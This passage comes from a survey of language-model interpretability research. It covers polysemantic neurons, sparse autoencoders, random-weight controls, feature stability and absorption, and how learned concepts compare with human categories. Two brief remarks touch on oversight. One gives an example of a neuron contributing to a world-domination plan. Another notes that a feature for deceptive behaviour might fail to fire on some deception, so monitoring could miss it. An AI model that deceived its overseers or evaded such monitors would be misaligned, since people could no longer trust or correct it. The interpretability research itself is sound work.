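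The result also depends on how far into the weak activations the auditor looks and on what counts as one meaning. For example, closely related idioms in two languages could count as one meaning or two. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and treats the percentages as a rough guide. When he examined small sets of neurons more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

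For the effects of next-token prediction alone, the 70% is more relevant than the 90%, because Qwen3-32B, unlike GPT-2 XL, has been through post-training.

### Strong and weak activations

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored the study that found Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" directions. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

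A definition of "single meaning" is too loose if someone can always think of a theme after seeing the examples. One remedy is to write the description first and then use it to predict new cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is a co-author, and the paper is the technical companion promised in his essay.

To test how much the weak activations matter, the researchers first ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers on each run. These layers are divided into groups of neurons, and the model uses only a few groups for each token. The prediction loss rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%.

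They then grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" according to which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for "Colorado" had a rare second mode for "Tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

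- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model used it to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that such a substitution could repair.
- A model used it to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

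This is a substantial reply to the charge that the descriptions are only hindsight. But the first test is fairly easy. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so "places in the western United States" might score nearly as well as "Colorado". The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also define a neuron's role by what it does in the network and treat similarity of meaning as secondary, so their question is partly different from Nanda's.

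Other studies confirm that the answer depends on how strongly the neuron activates. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who worked only with base models, compared neurons with features from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They tested how easily a judge could recognise the texts that activated a given neuron or feature. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the sample covered the whole range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept are consistently polysemantic, with different concepts occupying different ranges of activation. A correct description of the top range could therefore still leave out most of what the neuron responds to.

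Some concepts have no neuron of their own, even at the top of the activation range. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and none represents only "red". The transcoder had cleaner features for "red", each combining two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also searched the neurons and transcoder features for the best match to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. They are unsure whether the network represents such phrases as units or whether the transcoder creates those features.

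### Following a computation through neurons

If each neuron mixed many meanings, a researcher would need a great many neurons to account for even a simple behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by looking for a circuit for subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour.

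Each example was a pair of sentence openings that differed in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The researchers measured behaviour by m, the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, here "are" and "is". Other pairs placed a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the change in its activation between the two openings by an estimate of how much m changes with that activation. The neurons with the largest results formed the circuit.

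To check a circuit C, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average value, so that it no longer carried information about the particular sentence:

faithfulness = (m with only C active − m with nothing active) / (m in the full model − m with nothing active)

Suppose m is 4 in the full model, 0 when every neuron is held at its average, and 3.8 when only the circuit's neurons vary. The faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also did the reverse: they held the circuit's neurons at their averages and left the rest of the network intact. If m falls to nearly 0, the rest of the network cannot do the task without the circuit.

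About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller at the same faithfulness. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders because they used a noisier method to estimate each unit's influence and took the output of the whole feed-forward layer as the "neuron" baseline. That output already adds together the contributions of individual neurons, which made the baseline circuits about 100 times larger.

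A neuron in a small circuit can have more than one meaning. These sentence pairs differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so a neuron that also responds to chemistry, for example, would fit into the circuit just as well. The experiment does show that the network's use of grammatical number is concentrated in relatively few neurons, and that they can be found without a second network.

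Arora and colleagues looked at meaning more directly by asking the post-trained version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons for this question. From these, they picked 23 whose existing automated descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or suppressing any group except "state" changed the top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

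Transcoders recover many of the same neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders and found many features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. These features made up about half or more of all feature activity in the later layers of most of the models, but very little in the early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the features that matched a known set of arithmetic neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. At least in later layers, some of the readable features in a learned dictionary were therefore already neurons in the original network.

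Nanda's other objection applies even if most descriptions are right. A partial explanation of a neuron may miss some of what it does, and a neuron that looks harmless may have a different role in combination with others. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could contribute to a plan for world domination when it is active together with a representation of socks. Tracing circuits addresses this in principle, but in the Dallas example the researchers interpreted only 23 of 257 neurons, and they acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily. Averages also don't rule out important rare combinations, since a 2.9% rise in loss could include a few contexts in which the weak activations were essential. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models'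 inner workings, according to Newsroom America.

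## Are the readable features learned, or do they come from the tools and the data?

A high score for a feature's description means little unless we know how the same procedure scores a network that has learned nothing. A network with random weights is a natural comparison because it has the same architecture as a trained one and can process the same text.

### Features in a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia base models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and on three random versions of it. The first had the model's starting weights, which Pythia's developers had published. The second had new random weights, drawn so that each matrix kept the mean and variance of its trained counterpart. The third was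 like the second but kept the trained look-up tables for tokens. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that two occurrences of "tea" had different vectors.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test, in which a judge decides whether marked words fit the description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoders copied the representations were also broadly similar for the two. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This agrees with the 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, which found that such scores differed between trained and random networks.

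The description scores also barely depended on the quality of the autoencoder. On Pythia-1B, very small autoencoders with only four active features reconstructed the representations much less accurately than the standard ones, but their descriptions scored about the same.

Many features of the random networks responded to a single token. One responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". (Its automated description was about people or entities with authority over something, which misses the obvious pattern.) To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature,

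H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. In the trained networks, the average rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth.

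High entropy alone is not enough, since the control's features had high entropy only because they followed no pattern. But some features of the trained network had both high entropy and a good description, so they responded to many different words that had something in common. In the random networks, by contrast, features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse-scoring descriptions. Heap and colleagues object to average scores because they give a feature for one word as much credit as a feature for an abstract idea. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

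### Why random weights are enough

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text already has the right structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose a representation x is a sum of a few feature directions, written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change, but the list z does not, so an autoencoder could find the same features after the multiplication as before it.

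The second explanation is that random layers add such structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a non-linear function, then trained autoencoders on the outputs. Outputs from plain random noise were nearly as easy to rebuild from a few features as outputs from structured data. Word vectors also became easier to rebuild from a few features after passing through a random network. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

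The control suggests that readable features require a consistent vector for each token. Its layers were fully trained, but the descriptions failed because its tokens had no consistent vectors. The version with entirely random weights gave each token an arbitrary but consistent vector, and that was enough for good scores. The readable part of a random network is therefore probably the identity of the words in the text. This fits a 2024 chess study, cited by Heap and colleagues, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A feature for a single rare word with its own meaning, such as "serendipitous", already looks like a concept, but a chess concept such as a fork has no token of its own.

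### Different starts, different features

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can learn largely different features, whereas they should find roughly the same ones if the network had one true list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if the directions for detecting it and for writing it back both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The two autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B.

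Adding more training runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were readable. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a description score of 0.865, but its closest match in another run had a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the representations but doesn't give a complete list of what the model uses.

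How consistent the features are depends on the autoencoder's design. Older autoencoders, which penalise total activation, gave more consistent results than newer ones, which fix the number of active features. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should routinely report consistency, reached 0.80 using the newer kind with suitable settings, on a scale where 1 means identical features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, possibly because the dictionaries were smaller, at about 16,000 features, and because only the directions for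 writing features back had to match.

Removing stable features from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features because those are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones.

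As a group, the unstable features occupied nearly the same part of the representation space in every run, so they are not simply noise, but each run divided that part differently. A circle of months, for example, needs two dimensions, and any two axes at right angles describe it equally well. An autoencoder's starting weights may determine which directions it learns. In a simulation where some of the true features were squeezed into two dimensions, the autoencoders failed to recover those features individually but recovered the others almost perfectly.

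Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but descriptions of the features could still score highly. Of the two measures, only stability distinguished the trained network from the random one.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also found a difference between trained and random models when it searched for features in the raw dimensions of three models, without an autoencoder. None of 175 candidates reached the required accuracy in random versions of Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, while 11 did in the random version of Mistral 7B. An unsupervised search found only one feature across the random models, and it responded to words including "widely", "itched" and "installed".

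Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared the directions themselves. When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, the average interference between features cannot fall below a fixed minimum. Random directions came within 0.05% of that minimum. In 40 published sets of directions from trained models, interference was 0.6% to 20% above it. When autoencoders were trained on a random copy of a language model, interference was within 0.7% of the minimum in all ten layers tested. Training the language model therefore affects the directions the autoencoder finds, but this control measures only interference, not whether the features are readable as concepts.

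### An autoencoder with random parts

Experiments on random networks test whether the model has learned anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested the autoencoder. They kept a trained Gemma 2 2B and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, they fixed the directions for writing features back at random values. In another, they fixed the directions for detecting features at random values. In a third, they let the directions for writing back change but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or above.

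| Test | Fully trained | Best version with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last column combines the best results of different versions, most of them from the version whose directions could move, so it is less damning than it looks. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, so it can still learn a lot. The stricter versions did worse. With the directions for writing back completely fixed, the autoencoder explained 57% of the variance and scored about 0.55 on editing. With the directions for detection fixed, only about 30% of the features had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7.

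The results undermine the benchmarks. An autoencoder with 73,728 features will contain some that correlate with almost any concept by chance, and a test that picks the best match will give the autoencoder credit for it. But Gemma was trained in every version of the experiment, so the concepts could be in its representations whether or not the autoencoder isolated them. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders in general.

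They also tested recovery directly, using artificial data with 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, some much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The features the autoencoders recovered were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. If real models are similar, failing to find a feature is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept, particularly a rare one.

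### Descriptions that fail on new text

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that an automated description labelled "mentions of living rooms". It detected that phrase in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a positive example gets a higher value than a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description fit the examples it was based on, but the feature represented an English expression rather than a kind of room.

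Other descriptions were wrong even on familiar text. A feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 had a label about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Another feature, which responded mainly to full stops, helped to separate human writing from a chatbot's because of a flaw in the dataset, where the chatbot's texts more often ended with a full stop.

The choice of text can change a description too. Jørgensen and Hansen point to a 2021 study in which a neuron's apparent meaning depended on the dataset used to find its strongest examples. *FADE* (2025) adds that even people who inspect a feature's activations by hand sometimes miss the concept. For a feature that affects words related to "trouble", a description written from the strongest examples emphasised the phrase "into trouble", but descriptions that covered the feature's effect on the output were more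 faithful.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes that a good description should say which inputs activate a unit strongly and which do not. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests a description by having a language model write examples that should activate the feature and examples that should not. The description passes if the first group activates the feature more on average. This test is easy to pass, since even the description "furniture" would probably pass it for the living-room feature, so the paper also tests whether the description captures the feature's effect on the model's output.

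### Comparison with simpler methods

If autoencoders isolate the concepts that a model uses, their features should make it easier to detect a concept from a few examples or in unfamiliar text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, on subjects from grammar to front-page headlines. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary classifiers, then repeated the choice with a probe on autoencoder features as an extra option. The autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 datasets, but adding it slightly lowered average accuracy on the test data. Adding it also didn't improve accuracy overall when examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, the autoencoder probe did worse than an ordinary linear probe when some labels were wrong or when the test text differed from the training text.

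An earlier study found a small advantage for autoencoders on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the autoencoder probe use every token in a text while the ordinary probes used only the last. The autoencoder probe then outperformed the ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens.

The one success was a feature for ungrammatical text, which did better than an ordinary probe on sentences that a well-known dataset appears to have mislabelled. The researchers concede that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a small advantage, because the probe already learns from labelled examples.

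*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering text toward them, using 500 concepts per layer in chat versions of Gemma 2. Detection scores are AUCs. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and drop sharply if the text is not fluent, does not follow the instruction or does not express the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
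| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |

Bad descriptions explain most of the poor detection, since choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well without looking inside a model, so doing well on this test is weak evidence that a representation contains anything deeper than vocabulary. Choosing features with labelled examples didn't improve steering. The autoencoder steered worse than the difference between averages but better than the linear probe, which is also a simple method.

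*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) argues that most of the gap disappears if researchers choose features by their effect on the output, because the inputs that activate a feature are a poor guide to how well it steers. Jørgensen and Hansen disagree in part, because they found that skipping this selection step made little difference when they labeled features with human topic tags. Their autoencoder features steered about as well as a common form of fine-tuning on several subjects. Human tags may describe the inputs better than the automated labels did. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result doesn't show how well typical features steer.

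These disputes are about one tool, the autoencoder. When a simple probe detects a concept better than an autoencoder does, the representation must contain that concept in a form the probe can detect. The failures of autoencoders also don't affect tests that don't rely on them, such as removing the sentiment direction in Pythia.

### What a convincing test requires

To show that a base model learned a past-tense feature, researchers should first apply the method that found it to an untrained copy, ideally with random weights on the same scale as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that networks randomised in this way resembled the trained ones more closely than networks with the original starting weights did, and they speculate that scale may be the reason. A feature that responds to "walked", "went" and "sang", but not to "walk", would be much stronger evidence of learning than one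 that responds only to "walked", which would be unsurprising in a random network.

The description then needs testing on text that was not used to find the feature or write its label. This text should include passages that activate the feature only weakly and near misses such as "a painted door", where "painted" looks like a past tense but works as an adjective. If the claim is about past time in general and not English verbs, the test text should also include other languages.

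The next step is to suppress the feature, which should make past-tense verbs less likely and leave other predictions mostly unchanged. Removing random directions of the same size should not have this effect. The untrained copy is not useful for this test because its predictions are meaningless with or without the edit.

Finally, the result should hold when training is repeated from a new random start. Finding similar directions in two autoencoders isn't quite enough, because the features could still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which worked with an image model, recommends reporting how many matched pairs also agree in their effect on the output. Ideally, the language model itself should be retrained too. All 96 of Gerasimov and colleagues' main autoencoders used the same GPT-2, so their agreement can't show that another training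 run of GPT-2 would produce the same features. Their study included a random network, held-out text, ablations and repeated runs, but applied them to large groups of features and not to any single concept.

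## Do the learned concepts have the same boundaries as human ones?

A feature could pass all of these tests and still respond to a wider or narrower range of cases than its label suggests. This mismatch is easiest to measure for a concept whose boundary nobody disputes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the first letters of tokens. It treats a concept as the set of cases it covers, so "starts with b" is the set of all tokens that start with b, and it treats a feature as the set of tokens that activate it.

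One study examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, checking whether each had features that matched the tokens starting with each of the 26 letters. Among the features active on at least 70% of a letter's tokens, it selected the one active on the fewest tokens overall. This counted as a match if at least 70% of the feature's own tokens started with the letter. Only 5% of the 936 autoencoder-letter pairs matched. In 55% of pairs, the feature was active on almost all of the letter's tokens, typically 97%, but its total number of tokens was 2.7 times the letter's. If 1,000 tokens start with b, such a feature is active on about 2,700 tokens, and only 970 of them start with b. In most of the remaining pairs, the feature also covered at least one other letter.

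The feature for b was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". The extra tokens tended to have the letter in second place. Each letter's feature was active on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter in second but not first place, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens with the letter in neither place. Zhang and colleagues describe the learned concept as roughly "the letter near the start". Choosing the feature that fitted each letter best, instead of the smallest one, still gave a match rate of only 5%.

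Relations between concepts changed too. Every token that starts with "tw" also starts with "t", but in one autoencoder the feature for "tw" was also the feature for "w". Across 58,104 pairs in which one human concept contains another, the features had the same relation in only 0.8%. In 39%, both concepts had the same feature, and in 29% neither feature contained the other. The researchers got better results when they started from the features instead of the human concepts. When one feature lay inside another that was active on less than 1% of tokens, the first feature's concept was usually a kind of the second's. For example, features for Reuters and CNN lay inside one for news media.

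Letters are a hard test because a language model receives whole tokens and has to infer their spelling. The results also reflect the autoencoders more than the network. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports that on a similar letter task, linear probes on Gemma's representations did better than the features of every autoencoder tested. The representations therefore contained the letter information, but the autoencoder features had different boundaries.

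### Feature absorption

Features can also be too narrow. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", where a more specific feature for variants of that word was active instead. They use the term "feature absorption" for cases where a specific feature replaces a general one that should be active.

The sparsity penalty explains why an autoencoder's feature for "starts with s" can stay off when the word is "short". Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for "starts with s" and (0, 1) is the direction for everything else about "short", so that the network represents the word as (1, 1). An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs both features active to copy (1, 1). If it replaces (0, 1) with the combined direction (0.71, 0.71), it needs only that feature, and the one for s stays off. Both copies are exact, so with a penalty of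 1 per active feature, the loss falls from 2 to 1. The loss on other words that start with s doesn't change, so training favours the combined direction.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the autoencoder's unit for the general feature stopped responding whenever both were present.

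In Gemma, the feature for "short" pointed only slightly in the direction of the letter s, but it was so strongly active that it contributed about as much in that direction as the general "starts with s" feature normally did. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's tendency to name the correct first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the part that pointed towards s. The network was therefore still using the first letter of "short", although anyone watching the "starts with s" feature would have concluded that it wasn't. A feature for deceptive behaviour could similarly fail to activate in some cases of deception.

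Absorption occurred in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in those with more features and fewer active at once. Zhang and colleagues measured a trade-off in autoencoders with about 65,000 features. When 20 to 40 features were active at a time, 22% to 32% of a letter's tokens were absorbed, compared with at most 2.4% when 160 or more were active. But with 640 active, the main feature for a letter typically covered at least half the tokens of about nine letters. The boundary of a "learned concept" can therefore depend on how many features the researcher allows to be active at once.

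The standard account, in which a specific concept absorbs part of a general one that contains it, may also be too simple. Zhang and colleagues found that almost none of the 7,067 features that took over cases from a letter's feature were contained in it. One responded to "st" anywhere in a token, including "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with s. It competed with the feature for s on tokens such as "stasis", which fit both.

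### Categories and typical members

Most everyday categories have less definite boundaries than letters. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and they disagree about some borderline cases. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses data digitised from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated 1,049 items in 34 categories. It compares these ratings with the representations of more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion weights.

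They first grouped the items by vector similarity, into as many groups as there were human categories. Agreement with the human categories was about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word2vec did about as well, which suggests that simple word statistics are enough to produce much of this agreement.

They then checked whether more typical members of a category had vectors closer to the vector for the category's name. For example, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and human ratings of typicality was below 0.2 for most models. Word2vec and similar methods reached roughly 0.25 to 0.40, and BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best were worse at capturing typicality.

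Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, but lose nuance. The evidence for greater efficiency is weak, because part of their measure is how far items lie from the centre of their group in the model's own vector space. The method that formed the models' groups minimises this distance, so human categories were almost bound to score worse.

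*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement using a different method. The researchers tested base models and replaced single words, which can be ambiguous ("bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment), with descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite". They gave Llama 3 70B examples of descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description, and recorded its representation just before it named the word. With 24 examples, the model named exactly the right word 89% of the time.

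They compared these representations with human judgements, using the word vectors of an older method, FastText, as a baseline.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText | Limit set by human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings of how similar two words are | 0.78 | 0.46 | – |
| Choosing the odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% | 67.7% |
| Placing objects in human categories | 90.6% | 77.9% | – |

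Guessing would score 33.3% on the odd-one-out test, so the model's score was a little over halfway between chance and the human limit. People had made these choices from pictures, and the model did worst on the choices they had based on colour or texture.

The representations also predicted human ratings of graded properties, such as how fast different animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 category-property pairs. This is compatible with the weak typicality results, because speed is a single named property, while typicality depends on many properties at once. The network may also contain graded information that the distance between two word vectors doesn't capture. Xu and colleagues caution that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

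A model's vector for a word changes with context, which complicates any comparison based on a single vector per concept. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave base models from six families about 1,000 words, each in a neutral phrase and then in phrases that drew attention to, for example, sensory properties or typical situations. The change of phrase moved each word's vector differently, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation. Words that people had rated as more concrete tended to move in more similar directions than abstract ones.

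The 23 models arranged words in largely similar ways. At matching depths, the tables of word similarities from most pairs of models had an alignment score above 0.7, where 1 means the same arrangement apart from rotation and scale. The movements of words in one model also helped Hu and colleagues predict those of held-out words in another. They found less agreement when they scrambled the contexts or compared the models with word2vec, so the shared structure goes beyond simple word statistics. But the models learned from similar kinds of text and could all share an arrangement that differs from the human one, and the only direct link with people here is the concreteness ratings.

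### Circles, helices and single labels

Labels usually describe features one at a time, which works poorly for concepts that the network arranges on a curve. Word statistics favour a circular arrangement of cyclical concepts such as the months. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week in a cycle. Temperatures and years formed other curved shapes, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness.

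Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a feature points towards Monday. Its reading is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Someone might reasonably label it "Monday", but its reading is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. A second direction at right angles separates them, with readings of 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday. This second direction doesn't correspond to any ordinary concept on its own, but the two directions together give the order of the week.

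Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models represent numbers on a helix, which adds a third direction to a circle's two. In a simple version, the angle around the circle gives the last digit, and the height gives the size of the number. So 12 and 22 are at the same angle but different heights, while 19 and 20 are close in both. A reader who looked only at the angle would group 12 with 22, and one who looked only at the height would miss that they share a last digit.

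Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. In capture, a small, fixed set of features serves as coordinates for the whole curve, like the two directions for the week. In shattering, each part of the curve has its own feature, such as one per day. In dilution, many partly overlapping features cover the curve. They trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution. Together, the features preserved the curve, but this took many more features than the curve had dimensions.

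The individual labels can still be correct. On the temperature curve, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and a feature about extreme heat at the other. Neither label indicates that the two features belong to a single scale. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and so repeated every ten years, while others responded to the decade. A person could understand either kind, but would need both to identify a year.

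The network seems to use these curves. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved a representation from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly. Changing one feature at a time can instead push the representation off the curve, which they suggest helps explain why steering with single features often works poorly.

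To recover whole curves without labels, the researchers grouped features by which ones tended to be active together or to exclude one another. Grouping features that point in similar directions worked poorly, because two coordinates of the same curve can be at right angles. Grouping by activity recovered temperature and colour, as well as a structure that tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Nobody had been looking for this structure, but people could interpret it once it was plotted. However, the comparison of grouping methods used only three features for each of three known concepts, and the researchers regard their approach as a workaround until they have better tools.

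The autoencoder's design also affects the boundaries it finds. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every design builds in an assumption about how the network encodes concepts, which limits the concepts it can detect. In the study of Llama, the shape of the boundaries between the days of the week varied with the design.

### Concepts without names

English has no word for "the letter near the start", but the concept is easy to understand. Other learned concepts are familiar but not the ones a researcher would expect. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) studied how models answer questions such as what Bob eats after reading "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear". The models' representations identified the relevant fact as the second one rather than as the one about Bob. In lists of four facts, the position of the relevant fact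 explained 29% to 66% of the variation in representations between questions in three models, while the person's identity explained none. Zhou also averaged the change in the representation when the question switched from the first fact to the second. Adding this average to the representation of a question about the first fact of a new list often made the model answer with the second.

These three models had been through post-training, but Zhou found the same organisation in base models. In OLMo 2 7B, it appeared early in pretraining. A researcher searching for "the fact about Bob" might have missed it, even though "the second fact" is a concept people easily understand.

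It is harder to decide how to treat a feature that no short phrase describes. John Hewitt and two co-authors argued in 2025 that machines have concepts for which people have no words. Zhang and colleagues looked for such concepts in combinations of features. In one combination, the first feature responded to forms and translations of "add", and the second to verbs for arranging and sorting. Both were active on words meaning add, insert, attach, remove or delete, a coherent group without a common name. Of 120 such combinations, 31% had a good description of at most 20 words. The language model that wrote the descriptions found no pattern in six of the combinations.

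Single features were often no easier to describe with a rule. The same language model wrote a rule for 79% of a random sample of features, but only 26% of the sample had a rule that passed a test on new tokens. That test can be too lenient because it uses similar numbers of tokens on which the feature is active and inactive. Suppose a feature is active on 50 of 1,000 tokens, and a rule accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. In a balanced sample, 90% of the tokens the rule accepts are correct, but in the full set it accepts 45 correct tokens and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% are correct. For the letter b, Zhang and colleagues found a rule with an F1 score of 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

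A longer description can capture more exceptions, but a complete list of the tokens that activate a feature would fit perfectly without explaining anything. Longer descriptions can also contain false details, as those from natural language autoencoders do.

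## Is the next-token objective the cause, and do other objectives do better?

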